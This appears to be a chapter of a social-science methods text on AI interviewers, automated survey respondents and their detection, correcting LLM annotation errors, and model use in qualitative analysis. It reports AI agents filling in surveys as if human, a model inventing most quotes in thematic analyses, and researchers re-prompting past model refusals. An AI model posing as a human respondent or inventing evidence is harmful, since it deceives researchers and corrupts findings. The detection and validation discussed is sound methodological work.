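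Whether respondents prefer an AI interview depends on the alternative. In Geiecke and Jaravel's American study, 76% preferred the AI interview to text boxes, and 43% would choose an AI interviewer next time, while 19% would choose a human. In the German study, many respondents preferred a standard questionnaire for the next round, even though they had rated the AI interview well. An AI interview takes less work than writing an essay but more than ticking boxes. These ratings are probably too favourable because they leave out most people who gave up.

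A cheaper option is to add a single follow-up question to an ordinary survey. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,800 Americans. Answers became more specific and gave more reasons but added few new ideas. The survey took six minutes instead of three, and the first follow-up raised dropout by 2 to 3 percentage points.

In another version, the chatbot labelled each answer and asked the respondent whether the label was right. Respondents agreed too readily. On a question about why they thought the economy was doing well or badly, they accepted 81% of the labels, while independent coders agreed with 72%. A resident who mentions rents may likewise accept the label "worry about housing" just to move on, so the team should wait until after the interview to label answers.

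People may be more open with a machine. In Geiecke and Jaravel's AI interviews about a polarised election, some French respondents liked that the model did not judge them. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that some respondents felt more comfortable with an AI caller than with a person. But comfort doesn't guarantee honest answers. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewing, describes evidence that people disclosed more personal information to more conversational chatbots but also gave slightly more answers that made them look good. Better evidence comes from Chopra and Haaland's study of investing, in which people's answers to an AI interviewer predicted their choices months later.

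The interview can also change the opinion it is meant to record. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (IDEA at The Ohio State University, 2025) reports an experiment in which explaining their reasoning to a chatbot seemed to polarise people's views slightly. The immigration team should therefore ask its attitude questions before the interview. If it interviews residents only in towns with a centre and asks about attitudes afterwards, it could mistake the effect of the interview for the effect of the centre.

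### What the interviewer loses

An experienced interviewer builds trust over time and can set aside the interview guide when something more important comes up. Guven and colleagues expect these skills to be a substantial advantage in face-to-face interviews, and they recommend expert interviewers wherever a project can afford them. In their own experiment, five of the 20 students who talked to the model skipped questions, while none of the 21 who talked to a person did, which hints at weaker rapport with the model. Students may find it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have grown tired of its follow-up questions.

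In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), most of the 15 people who reflected on a bot-led interview were sceptical, though one thought that AI might reduce interpersonal bias. A participant in *Ethics and Social Responsibility in AI-Assisted Interviewing* (2026) said that "AI does not have the real expressions of a normal human being". Participants in that study worried most about vulnerable interviewees, whose trust is hard to win and easily damaged. They also said that an interviewer who keeps glancing at AI suggestions can seem uninterested, so giving a human interviewer an AI assistant doesn't solve the problem.

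Chat interviews conducted by AI also lose the setting. An ethnographer in a café can notice the room go quiet when someone walks in, but a chat window records only a short answer and perhaps a delay, and the model cannot connect the delay with the person who just arrived. This loss matters less to a survey researcher who wants reasons from several hundred residents than it does to the ethnographer.

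### Answers that no person wrote

Respondents are also most likely to use a model on open questions. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) separates three cases that headlines tend to merge. A person may ask a chatbot to help with an answer, or may give an AI agent the link to a survey and let it fill in everything. The third case, which is much harder to bring about, is an agent that holds its own account on a survey panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, and answers one survey after another without human involvement. In all three cases the researcher believes that a person answered, unlike in studies where researchers deliberately simulate participants.

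In November 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood brought the problem of AI survey respondents to prominence with an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which described building and testing an autonomous agent that could complete surveys. The abstract, reprinted in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. Rothschild and colleagues accept that an agent can complete a survey, but object that Westwood did not show one going undetected on a real panel and did not release the code. PNAS rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

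The newest estimate of how often chatbots answer online surveys also comes from Prolific. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that ran Prolific's own detection tool on about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks, the tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Old-fashioned scripts probably produced most of the flagged MTurk responses, because those answers were poor and the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly all measures.

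The researchers had tested the tool on 125 surveys completed by AI systems and 124 completed by people, and it classified every one correctly. This is reassuring, but the test was too small to confirm a rate below 1%. Even with no errors in 124 human surveys, the false alarm rate could be as high as 2.4%, so all the flagged responses on the 12 panels could be false alarms. The tool might also miss kinds of agents not included in the test. Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, noted that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine the tool.

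AI-assisted answers are much more common. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for typical features of such answers in surveys with 250 participants and found them in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They found no agents that operated a browser. Measures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the answers. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, since someone who composes an answer types differently from someone who copies one.

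Many researchers still rely on their own impression to spot AI-written answers. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 had noticed such answers, most often because of their style, and only five of those 44 had used a detection tool. Style is a weak signal, and relying on it in the immigration survey could lead the team to discard answers from a careful writer or from a migrant who used a chatbot only to correct the grammar.

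### How much damage a few responses do

Suppose a survey gets 1,500 responses and half the residents support the centre. If 5% of the responses are automated and all choose "support", those 75 are added to about 712 supporters among the 1,425 real respondents. Measured support is then 52.5%, so an even split looks like a five-point lead.

If automated responses make up a share c of the sample and always pick the same option, and a share p of people truly choose that option, the survey overstates it by c × (1 − p). For an option that 50% of people choose, the result rises by half a point when 1% of responses are automated and by eight points when 16% are. The error is largest for rare answers. If 2% of residents have joined a protest, and the 5% of responses that are automated all say yes, the survey will report almost 7%.

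The usual margin of error for 1,500 people is about 2.5 points, as large as the contamination error in the first example. With 15,000 responses, the margin falls to 0.8 points, but the contamination error stays at 2.5. Automated responses that enter only the second of two surveys would also look like a change in attitudes.

Automated answers distort a survey's total most when they all choose the same option. If they split as people's answers do, the total doesn't change. However, Verasight, a company that sells surveys, warns in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) that AI agents do not answer substantive questions as people do. Automated answers also shrink real differences between groups when they are equally common and alike in every group, as evenly spread labelling errors do. If 5% of answers are automated, a true gap of 10 points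 becomes 9.5.

### Defences and whom they exclude

| Source of respondents | Main protection | Main cost | Who is likely to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified online panel | The company checks accounts and devices and tracks behaviour over time | Fees, and reliance on checks that the researcher often cannot inspect | People who don't join panels |
| Probability sample with postal invitations | Nobody can sign up without an invitation | Postage, reminders, incentives and time | People missing from the address list, and those who ignore the letter |
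| Telephone | An interviewer talks to the respondent | Interviewers' time and many unanswered calls | People who don't pick up unknown numbers |
| In person | The researcher can see who answers | Travel and staff, so samples are usually smaller | People who are rarely at home or live far away |

Respondents on a verified panel can be real people and still not be representative. Geiecke and Jaravel recruited 422 French voters on Prolific just before the 2024 election. Among those who planned to vote, 66% favoured the left and 14% the far right. In the election, the left won 28% of the vote and the far right 29%. A panel like this is better suited to experiments on question wording than to estimating how many residents oppose the centre.

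In a probability sample, everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. The team could draw addresses in each town and mail a single-use code to each, which keeps out agents that sign up for surveys in bulk. An invited resident could still ask a chatbot to write the answers. If the team samples from a register of long-term residents, it may miss recent arrivals, which matters in a study of immigration.

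Telephone calls protect less against AI-generated answers than they used to, since the technology that lets a model make a survey call could also let one answer it. Guven and colleagues had students type their answers in a room next to the interviewers, which is much safer but hard to do with 1,500 people. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, thinks going back to in-person research alone would be "extremely regressive" because online samples are usually more diverse.

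For the immigration team, a reasonable compromise is to base the main estimates on a postal probability sample and check them against a smaller group of face-to-face interviews in the same towns. Before seeing the results, the team should decide which suspicious responses to remove, because that choice can change the finding. It should then report the estimates with and without those responses. The team will also need fresh evidence on automated responses when fieldwork starts. In April 2026, Gordon said he would not feel confident predicting the situation even a couple of months ahead.

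## Annotating text with a language model and correcting its errors

The immigration team wants to know how many of its 20,000 written answers are hostile to asylum seekers, and whether hostility is more common in towns with a centre. A language model will label some answers wrongly, so the team has to find out how many errors it makes, and of what kind, before it can trust a comparison between towns.

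Social scientists took up this method quickly after 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than paid crowd workers. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025 to see how early users applied it. They found 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers, nearly all of them annotation. In 29 tasks, the researchers gave the model only a word or short phrase to define the concept. In 8 tasks they reported no validation, and 5 of those supplied data for the paper's main analysis. The exact counts depend partly on one person's judgement, because two people each read about half of the papers and one then reviewed the other's work, but the gaps in definition and validation are too large for this to matter much.

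### Defining the concept and writing the codebook

A codebook defines each category and gives rules for borderline cases. To define "hostile", the team has to decide whether it covers a complaint that newcomers push up rents, a demand to close the centre, or a joke. Desai and colleagues quote a published prompt in which the only instruction is to answer 1 or 0 for whether a post is offensive. People given such a vague instruction can ask what it means, and they often have similar training in the subject. A model's interpretation of "offensive" comes from its training data, and nobody can trace which meaning it applied.

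*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) describes SILICON, a workflow that begins with the codebook. Research assistants label the same sample separately, discuss their disagreements and label it again until they agree well enough. They repeat this with new samples until they agree on one at the first attempt, then write down the rules they have been using. On six tasks from management research, GPT-4o agreed better with expert labels when its prompt contained the refined codebook instead of a first draft. The gain was between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison favoured the refined codebook because the experts had used it to label the texts, but gains of this size still show that a hasty definition can be far from what researchers mean.

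In tests by Halterman and Keith, cited by Desai and colleagues, detailed definitions in the prompt sometimes lowered a model's performance. But *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) warns that people and models using different codebooks may end up measuring different things. A sensible compromise is for human coders to follow the full codebook while researchers try several wordings of the same rules on the model and keep the one that best reproduces the human labels. As with screening prompts, the final test needs texts not used in these trials. Giving the model a role or asking it to reason step by step seems to matter less. On one of the SILICON tasks, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts stayed between 0.58 and 0.61 across six such variants.

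The codebook also needs a label for texts that do not contain the answer. Suppose the team is recording which party each resident blames, and one resident complains about a famous politician without mentioning a party. The model may fill in the politician's party from its training data, producing a label that is true of the politician but does not describe what the resident wrote.

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three recent models on short texts about ordinary people who shared a name with one of 995 public figures. When the text contradicted the famous person's biography, all three models followed the text. When the text gave no occupation, however, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often than for invented names. Almost all these labels were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would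 not have exposed the error. A prompt that promised a bonus for specific labels made the problem worse. Warning the model that the person might only share a famous name, or masking the names, eliminated it, though both remedies had drawbacks when the model labelled gender.

### Choosing a model and keeping a backup

General rankings are a poor guide to which model will label a particular set of texts best. Cheng and colleagues compared four closed models, which run only on their companies' servers, with three open-weight ones. The table gives each group's best agreement with human labels, on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement.

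| Task | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.92 (GPT-4o) | 0.94 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Breakdowns in customer dialogues | 0.73 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.74 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Sense of connectedness in product texts | 0.69 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.63 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Purpose of business proposals | 0.61 (GPT-4o) | 0.57 (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Criticism of academic papers | 0.57 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1) |
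| Product attributes in reviews | 0.55 (o3-mini) | 0.50 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Toxic language | 0.47 (GPT-4o) | 0.39 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Intent of customer messages | 0.43 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.25 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Type of connectedness | 0.37 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.34 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

An open-weight model scored highest on three tasks. On three others, no model reached 0.5, the minimum that Cheng and colleagues recommend. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but results varied between tasks, which is a reason to test several models on the team's own texts. Scores were generally lowest when a text could have several labels. The team might therefore ask the model separate questions about whether an answer mentions housing, crime or schools.

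Researchers can no longer use a closed model once its owner retires it, whereas human annotators who leave can train successors. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its user interface in 2025, restored it and withdrew it again in 2026. A closed model can also change while it is still available. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, cite a test in which GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month although OpenAI had announced no update. Peer review can take longer than a model stays available, so the team may be unable to rerun its annotation when a reviewer asks for a change.

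Cheng and colleagues recommend finding an open-weight backup for a closed model before labelling the full dataset. Researchers run the open-weight candidates on a hand-labelled sample and check whether any of them is about as accurate as the closed model. The test needs only 100 to 200 texts, and it shows whether other researchers could produce similar labels after the company withdraws the closed model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains how to set up this workflow with local models in Python and R.

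In SILICON's tests, every task led by a closed model had at least one open-weight alternative with no statistically detectable difference in accuracy. This held even for customer messages, where the table shows scores of 0.43 and 0.25. It doesn't show that the models are equally accurate, because a small sample can't detect modest differences. If two models are tested on 200 texts and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of those texts, the margin of error for the gap in their accuracy is about six percentage points. A stronger check is to run the backup model on all 20,000 answers and see whether the comparison between towns gives the same result.

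Cost should rarely prevent a second run. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes most of the expense to sending texts to the model one at a time. Grouping them is cheaper, but the model's label for one text may then influence its label for the next. Researchers should therefore run the human-labelled sample through the model in groups of the same size as the other texts.

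### Labelling a sample by hand and measuring agreement

People should label a random sample of texts without seeing the model's labels. Hiding which town an answer comes from also helps, because an annotator who expects more hostility near a centre may find it there. At least two people should label each text, and their training matters a good deal. In one SILICON task, assistants who had helped develop the codebook reached an agreement of 0.61 with one another, while those who had only received the finished version reached 0.23.

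Rare categories need more labels. If 1% of answers contain a threat, 500 random answers will include about five, too few to estimate reliably how many the model misses. The team can label a larger share of the answers the model has flagged, as long as it records each answer's chance of selection and weights the results to match, so that an answer with a one-in-fifty chance gets a weight of 50.

Suppose the team also collects 10,500 posts from local online groups. People label a random sample of 500, and the model labels the same 500.

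| | Model: hostile | Model: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hostile | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| People: not hostile | 50 | 330 | 380 |
| Total | 160 | 340 | 500 |

The model and the people agree on 440 posts, or 88%, but a program that labelled every post "not hostile" would agree with the people on 76%. Cohen's kappa, the scale used in the SILICON table, corrects for agreement expected by chance and would give that program a score of zero. The people call 24% of posts hostile and the model 32%, so if they labelled at random in these proportions, they would agree on 0.24 × 0.32 + 0.76 × 0.68, or about 59%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.88 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), which gives about 0.70.

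Desai and colleagues found that most papers reported raw agreement or a correlation. Some used very small samples, in one case 50 posts out of 68,000. Researchers compared a language model with other software in 16 tasks. In 8 of these they used off-the-shelf tools, and in 6 of those 8 they had not checked the tool on their own material.

Agreement with people is also only one kind of evidence for construct validity. The team could collect answers that are angry about rents or traffic but say nothing against asylum seekers, and see whether the model labels them hostile. If it often does, it is partly measuring anger. Researchers reported some validation for 42 tasks, but only one kind of validation for 28 of them.

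### Why an accurate model can still mislead

Labelling errors create a false gap when they are more common in one group of towns, and this can happen even when the model is accurate overall. Suppose again that 20% of answers are hostile in both groups, but that the model now identifies only 90% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of the other answers in towns without a centre and 15% in towns with one. The share it reports as hostile is:

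- without a centre: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%
- with a centre: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 30%

The model labels 90% of all answers correctly if the two groups are equally large, but its labels show an eight-point gap between them that does not exist. With 1,000 answers from each group, this gap is about four times its standard error, and more data makes it look more certain.

Ludwig and colleagues explain the problem by separating prediction from estimation. In prediction, researchers use text to forecast an outcome such as a share price, and the main danger is leakage. In estimation, which includes annotation, the model's output replaces a measurement that people could have made by careful reading. They prove that a model's labels can safely replace human ones, whatever the research question, only if the two are always identical. Researchers cannot tell from an accuracy figure whether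 the errors are related to the variable of interest.

They also used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for a company, then related the labels to later share returns. Both the size and the direction of the relationship depended on the combination of model and prompt.

The ordinary margin of error doesn't include the variation that comes from the choice of model and prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less and less often as the dataset grew. Intervals that included this variation remained reliable.

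Models also err in different directions. According to *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a lenient model can make online discussion look safer than it is, while a model that overuses neutral labels can make public opinion look less polarised. Switching models halfway through a project could therefore reverse a finding even if the analysis stays the same.

### LLM hacking

A researcher can try several models and prompts and keep the combination that gives the result they like best. This is deliberate LLM hacking, a new form of researcher degrees of freedom. LLM hacking can also be accidental, when an honest researcher chooses one reasonable combination and reaches a wrong conclusion.

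To measure both, researchers repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

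The best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases and the smallest ones in about half. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. GPT-4o had the lowest overall error rate. When the human labels showed no difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time, compared with the conventional 5% limit. When the human labels did show a difference, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time.

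Researchers could easily produce a false finding deliberately through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. High accuracy gave limited protection. On one task, a combination with an F1 score of 93% (a measure that combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct) still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

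The 31% figure may overstate the risk for a careful team. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by keyword, and the average includes prompts that a team would have discarded after testing. A result also counted as wrong if it was just significant at the 5% level with human labels but just missed significance with the model's labels, even if the two estimates were almost the same. However, the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Adjusting for these factors seems unlikely to bring a false positive rate of 26% down to 5%.

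Larger models did better in this test, but the gains shrank with size. Llama's error rate fell from 50% to 37% as the model grew from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and only to 32% at 70 billion. Nobody appears to have repeated the test with 2026 models, but Wang and Song's results show that recent models can still make errors that depend on whom a text mentions, and such errors distort comparisons between groups.

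The team can make hacking harder by publicly registering its models, prompts and selection rule before seeing any results, then reporting the findings from every registered combination. This limits the team's ability to pick favourable results, but it does not remove an error that all the combinations share.

### Correcting the estimate

A small set of human labels can remove the bias. The share of posts that people would call hostile equals the average of the model's labels plus the average difference between the human and model labels. The team can calculate the model's average for all its posts at almost no cost, and it needs people to label only a random sample to estimate the average difference.

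In the team's data, the model labels 30% of the 10,000 posts outside the sample as hostile. In the separate sample of 500, people label 24% as hostile and the model 32%. The corrected estimate is:

30% + (24% − 32%) = 22%

If the sample is random, this estimate is right on average, no matter how inaccurate the model is. It differs from the 24% in the human sample because the model labels a slightly larger share of those 500 posts hostile than of the other 10,000. The sample therefore probably includes slightly too many hostile posts by chance, and the correction adjusts for that.

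A poor model only makes the estimate less precise. In the sample, the human label minus the model's label is −1 for the 50 false positives, +1 for the 10 false negatives and 0 for the other 440 posts. The average is −0.08 and the variance is 60/500 − 0.08², or 0.1136. The standard error has one part for the sample and one for the model's average:

√(0.1136/500 + 0.30 × 0.70/10,000) ≈ 1.6 points

The human sample alone has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/500), or 1.9 points. Without the model, people would have to label about 735 posts to reach 1.6 points, so the model's 10,000 labels add as much precision as about 235 more human labels. The uncorrected 30% has a much smaller standard error of about 0.5 points, but that figure doesn't account for the bias from the model's labeling errors.

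The correction doesn't always improve precision. If the model had made 70 false positives and 30 false negatives, the estimate would still be 22%, but its standard error would be 2.0 points, slightly larger than with the human sample alone. Some versions of the method give the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable.

Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to regression to compare groups. They first regress the model's labels on whether a town has a centre, which gives the false gap of eight points. They then regress the model's errors in the human sample on the same variable. The errors raise measured hostility by two points in towns without a centre and by ten in towns with one, which is also a gap of eight points. Subtracting the gap in errors from the gap in labels leaves zero. The human sample has to include enough answers from both kinds of town, because a correction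 based on one kind would not transfer to the other.

The economists tested this on United States congressional bills that trained annotators had already sorted by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and used the human labels for only 250 of them. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased. For every model and prompt, the corrected estimates were reliable and, on average, more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

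The correction also limits LLM hacking, since the corrected results from every model and prompt estimate the same quantity. Model retirement becomes less serious too, because the team can relabel the posts with another model and correct its errors with the same 500 human labels. The human sample is therefore the part of the project most worth preserving.

Corrections that protect against false positives also produce more false negatives. Suppose the team has 5,000 model-labelled answers and 250 human-labelled ones from each kind of town, with the error rates from the earlier example. The standard error of the corrected gap is about 2.9 points. If centres really raised hostility by five points, the team would get a significant result only about 40% of the time. To raise this to the conventional 80%, it would need about 780 human labels from each kind of town. The LLM hacking tests showed the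 same trade-off. A team should therefore decide how small an effect it wants to detect before deciding how many texts people will label.

### When the human labels are wrong

Human annotators also make mistakes, and the correction doesn't remove them. The 22% estimates what the annotators would have said about all the posts. If they are quicker to read the same angry complaint as hostile when it comes from a town with a centre, the corrected gap will include their bias, which is another reason to hide the town from them.

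Errors in the human labels also make agreement hard to interpret. If the model and the annotators are each right about 90% of posts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which makes the model look worse than it is. But if both misread the same sarcastic posts, they may agree on almost every post and still be wrong about 10% of them. Cheng and colleagues suspect such shared errors in the task on customer messages, where the models mostly agreed more closely with the less trained assistants than with the experts.

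They also simulated the benefit of better labels. In one scenario, the human reference labels were wrong 15% of the time. In the other, a better codebook reduced this to 2% and also made the models more accurate. Estimates in the first scenario were 30% below the true effect, and only 32% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. In the second, estimates were 7.5% too low, and 90% of the intervals contained the true value. Good labels greatly reduce the error, but the remaining shortfall suggests that the team should still correct its estimates.

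Several models cannot replace human annotators, because the models' training data overlaps and they tend to make the same errors. When SILICON took a majority vote among the three best models, agreement with the experts improved on some tasks but fell on customer messages. When two people label a post differently, researchers can examine the disagreement, ask them to explain their choices and change the codebook.

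Annotators sometimes disagree because a text has more than one reasonable reading. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their workflow assumes a single correct label, which may not suit research on how perceptions differ. For a joke about the centre, the team could report how many annotators found it hostile instead of using the majority label, or leave the joke for the ethnographer to interpret. Researchers might also define hostility as whatever a particular model labels hostile. Ludwig and colleagues point out that this makes the estimate correct by definition but leaves it unclear what anyone has learned if the next model reverses the result.

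### What to report

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, present 14 items, each supported by more than two-thirds of an expert panel. The items include the model and prompt details that Argyle and colleagues ask for, and a description of the people who checked the output. The full checklist, *GUIDE-LLM*, covers how many people checked the output, what expertise they had, how they chose the texts, how well they agreed and whether their feedback led to changes in the prompt. Comparison with other models is optional because too few panel members supported it, but the team should report it anyway, given the evidence on LLM hacking.

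Papers often don't report refusals. A model may decline to label an offensive text, or a company's filter may block it. Desai and colleagues describe one team that discarded posts that triggered a filter and another that repeated the request until the model gave a number. If the refused texts differ from the rest, either choice can change the result. Suppose 20% of the 20,000 answers are hostile and the model refuses 600, of which 80% are hostile. Dropping the refusals lowers measured hostility to about 18%. If refusals are more common in towns with a centre, dropping them will also hide part of a real difference. People should label the refused answers, or a random sample if there are too many, and researchers should report the number of refusals for each group of towns.

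## Interpreting interviews and field notes

The annotation methods described so far need a definition that trained people apply in the same way, and much ethnographic material doesn't allow one. Suppose a shopkeeper, asked about the local refugee reception centre, replies, "No trouble here. You learn who you can talk to." An annotator would have to decide whether that is hostile, while an ethnographer wants to know what the shopkeeper meant and why it came up in that conversation. A researcher who grew up in the town may hear a warning, one whose parents were refugees may hear an apology, and the shopkeeper might not have said it to both of them.

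Interpretive researchers therefore treat their own position (their background, relationships and theoretical commitments) as part of the method. Glessmer (2026) quotes the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who call subjectivity "a resource for research" and reject the idea that coding (attaching short labels to passages) "can ever be accurate". Two ethnographers could give different but equally sound accounts of the same town. If they agreed with each other, or with a model, that would not show that either account was right, so agreement statistics are of little use here.

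Many interview studies are less interpretive than this. *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction between "small q" and "Big Q" research. "Small q" research follows a set procedure and is common in health research. In "Big Q" research, the researcher's values and theory of knowledge shape the whole study. If the immigration team only wants to know which of six worries each interviewee mentioned, it is doing annotation and can check a model in the usual way.

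### Reflexive thematic analysis, with and without a model

Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis is an influential Big Q method. It has six phases, and researchers often return to earlier ones.

| Phase | What the ethnographer does | What researchers have used a model for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Familiarisation | Reads and rereads interviews and notes | Transcribing, translating, searching |
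| 2. First labels | Gives passages short labels, such as "checking who is listening" | Proposing labels, with reasons |
| 3. First themes | Groups labels that seem to share a meaning | Proposing groups |
| 4. Reviewing themes | Returns to the material, then splits, merges or drops themes | Suggesting other readings and passages that don't fit |
| 5. Defining and naming | Writes down the central idea of each theme and its limits | Drafting names and definitions |
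| 6. Writing up | Builds an argument from themes and extracts | Usually nothing |

A theme needs a central idea. "The councillor" is only a topic, while "people test one another before they speak" could be a theme.

Researchers have divided the work between themselves and the model in different ways. Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, gave models phases 2 to 5 and kept the first reading and the writing for people. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), researchers reviewed the model's proposals after each phase. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the model extracted statements from translated transcripts but did not propose themes. The researchers compared its output with an independent human analysis for two of their five groups,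 and used it for the other three only after finding that the results largely overlapped.

Translation can settle an interpretation before the analysis begins. A dialect word for newcomers may be affectionate or contemptuous depending on who uses it, and an English translation can usually convey only one of these attitudes. The ethnographer should keep the original next to the translation and go back to the recording for any passage the argument depends on.

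A model can search for passages about people falling silent even if nobody used the word "silence", but as in a literature search, missed passages can go unnoticed. Counts are also unreliable. In *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026) got different frequencies from Microsoft Copilot when they repeated the same prompt on the same 23 interviews.

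### The open letter and the replies

Some researchers want no model in any of these phases. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 experienced qualitative researchers from 32 countries, including Braun and Clarke, reject even its use for first labels. They give three reasons:

- Models predict text statistically and cannot make meaning.
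- Reflexive analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", so it should remain human work.
- Generative AI harms the environment and, as Glessmer (2026) summarises the point, the workers who filter out toxic content.

Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) consider generative AI invalid for qualitative coding, partly because nobody can see how it reaches its output. *Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) argues that placing a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions in which sound knowledge can emerge.

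The replies mostly defend a limited use. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, regard AI as legitimate support, much like the software researchers already use to organise transcripts, when the researcher keeps close control. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' worries but thinks they count against analysis led by AI, not against every use of it. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* proposes using the model as a second reader that suggests alternative readings and cases that contradict the researcher's account. The ethnographer could give it the theme about testing one another and ask which conversations are better explained by shyness.

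Other papers emphasise scale. *DeTAILS* (2025), which presents a tool for thematic analysis, notes that some collections of Reddit posts are so large that reading them all reflexively is nearly impossible. Simons, Zichert and Wüthrich (2025), in *Large Language Models for History, Philosophy, and Sociology of Science*, expect models to help trace how concepts change across large archives, but warn that models trained mainly on contemporary text may flatten older vocabulary. Models could flatten a town's dialect in the same way.

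De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, objects that the letter's signatories generalize from reflexive analysis to all qualitative research. This is only partly fair. The title and abstract reject only the use of AI in reflexive approaches, so a reviewer shouldn't cite the letter against a small q study that sorts interview answers into fixed categories. But one of the signatories' main objections, that "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice", is much broader. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, attributes the letter to its signatories' sense of who they are, but their arguments could be right even if that were true.

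### Arguments that depend on how good the models are

The claim that models invent evidence is the easiest to test. In September 2024, Jowsey (the letter's first author), Stapleton and others gave Copilot five published health datasets and a single prompt asking for a complete thematic analysis in 800 words. On average, 58% of the quotes in Copilot's reports were invented, and most of its themes and quotes came from the first two or three pages of material that sometimes exceeded 150 pages. The team also searched the datasets for the quotes in the published human analyses and could not find about 15% of them, but some may come from unreleased interviews, because one study released only 15 of its 54.

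De Paoli repeated the test on one of the datasets, which covered 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners. Of the eight quotes Copilot had produced from this dataset, seven were invented and one was altered. De Paoli gave GPT-4o one interview at a time and had it do the labelling and grouping in separate steps. All 21 quotes in a sample came from the data, though the model had left words out of four. With a sample this small, the true rate of invented quotes could still be as high as 13%, but the contrast with Copilot shows that much of the problem came from the procedure. A simple program can also catch invented quotes before they reach a reader by searching the transcripts for each one.

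Shallow themes are harder to catch. De Paoli matched most of the human analysts' themes to model-generated ones by comparing names and descriptions, which is a lenient test. The analysts had identified the façade that parents keep up as a way of coping. The closest GPT-4o theme was "Coping Mechanisms and Strategies", which would fit almost any study of parents under strain.

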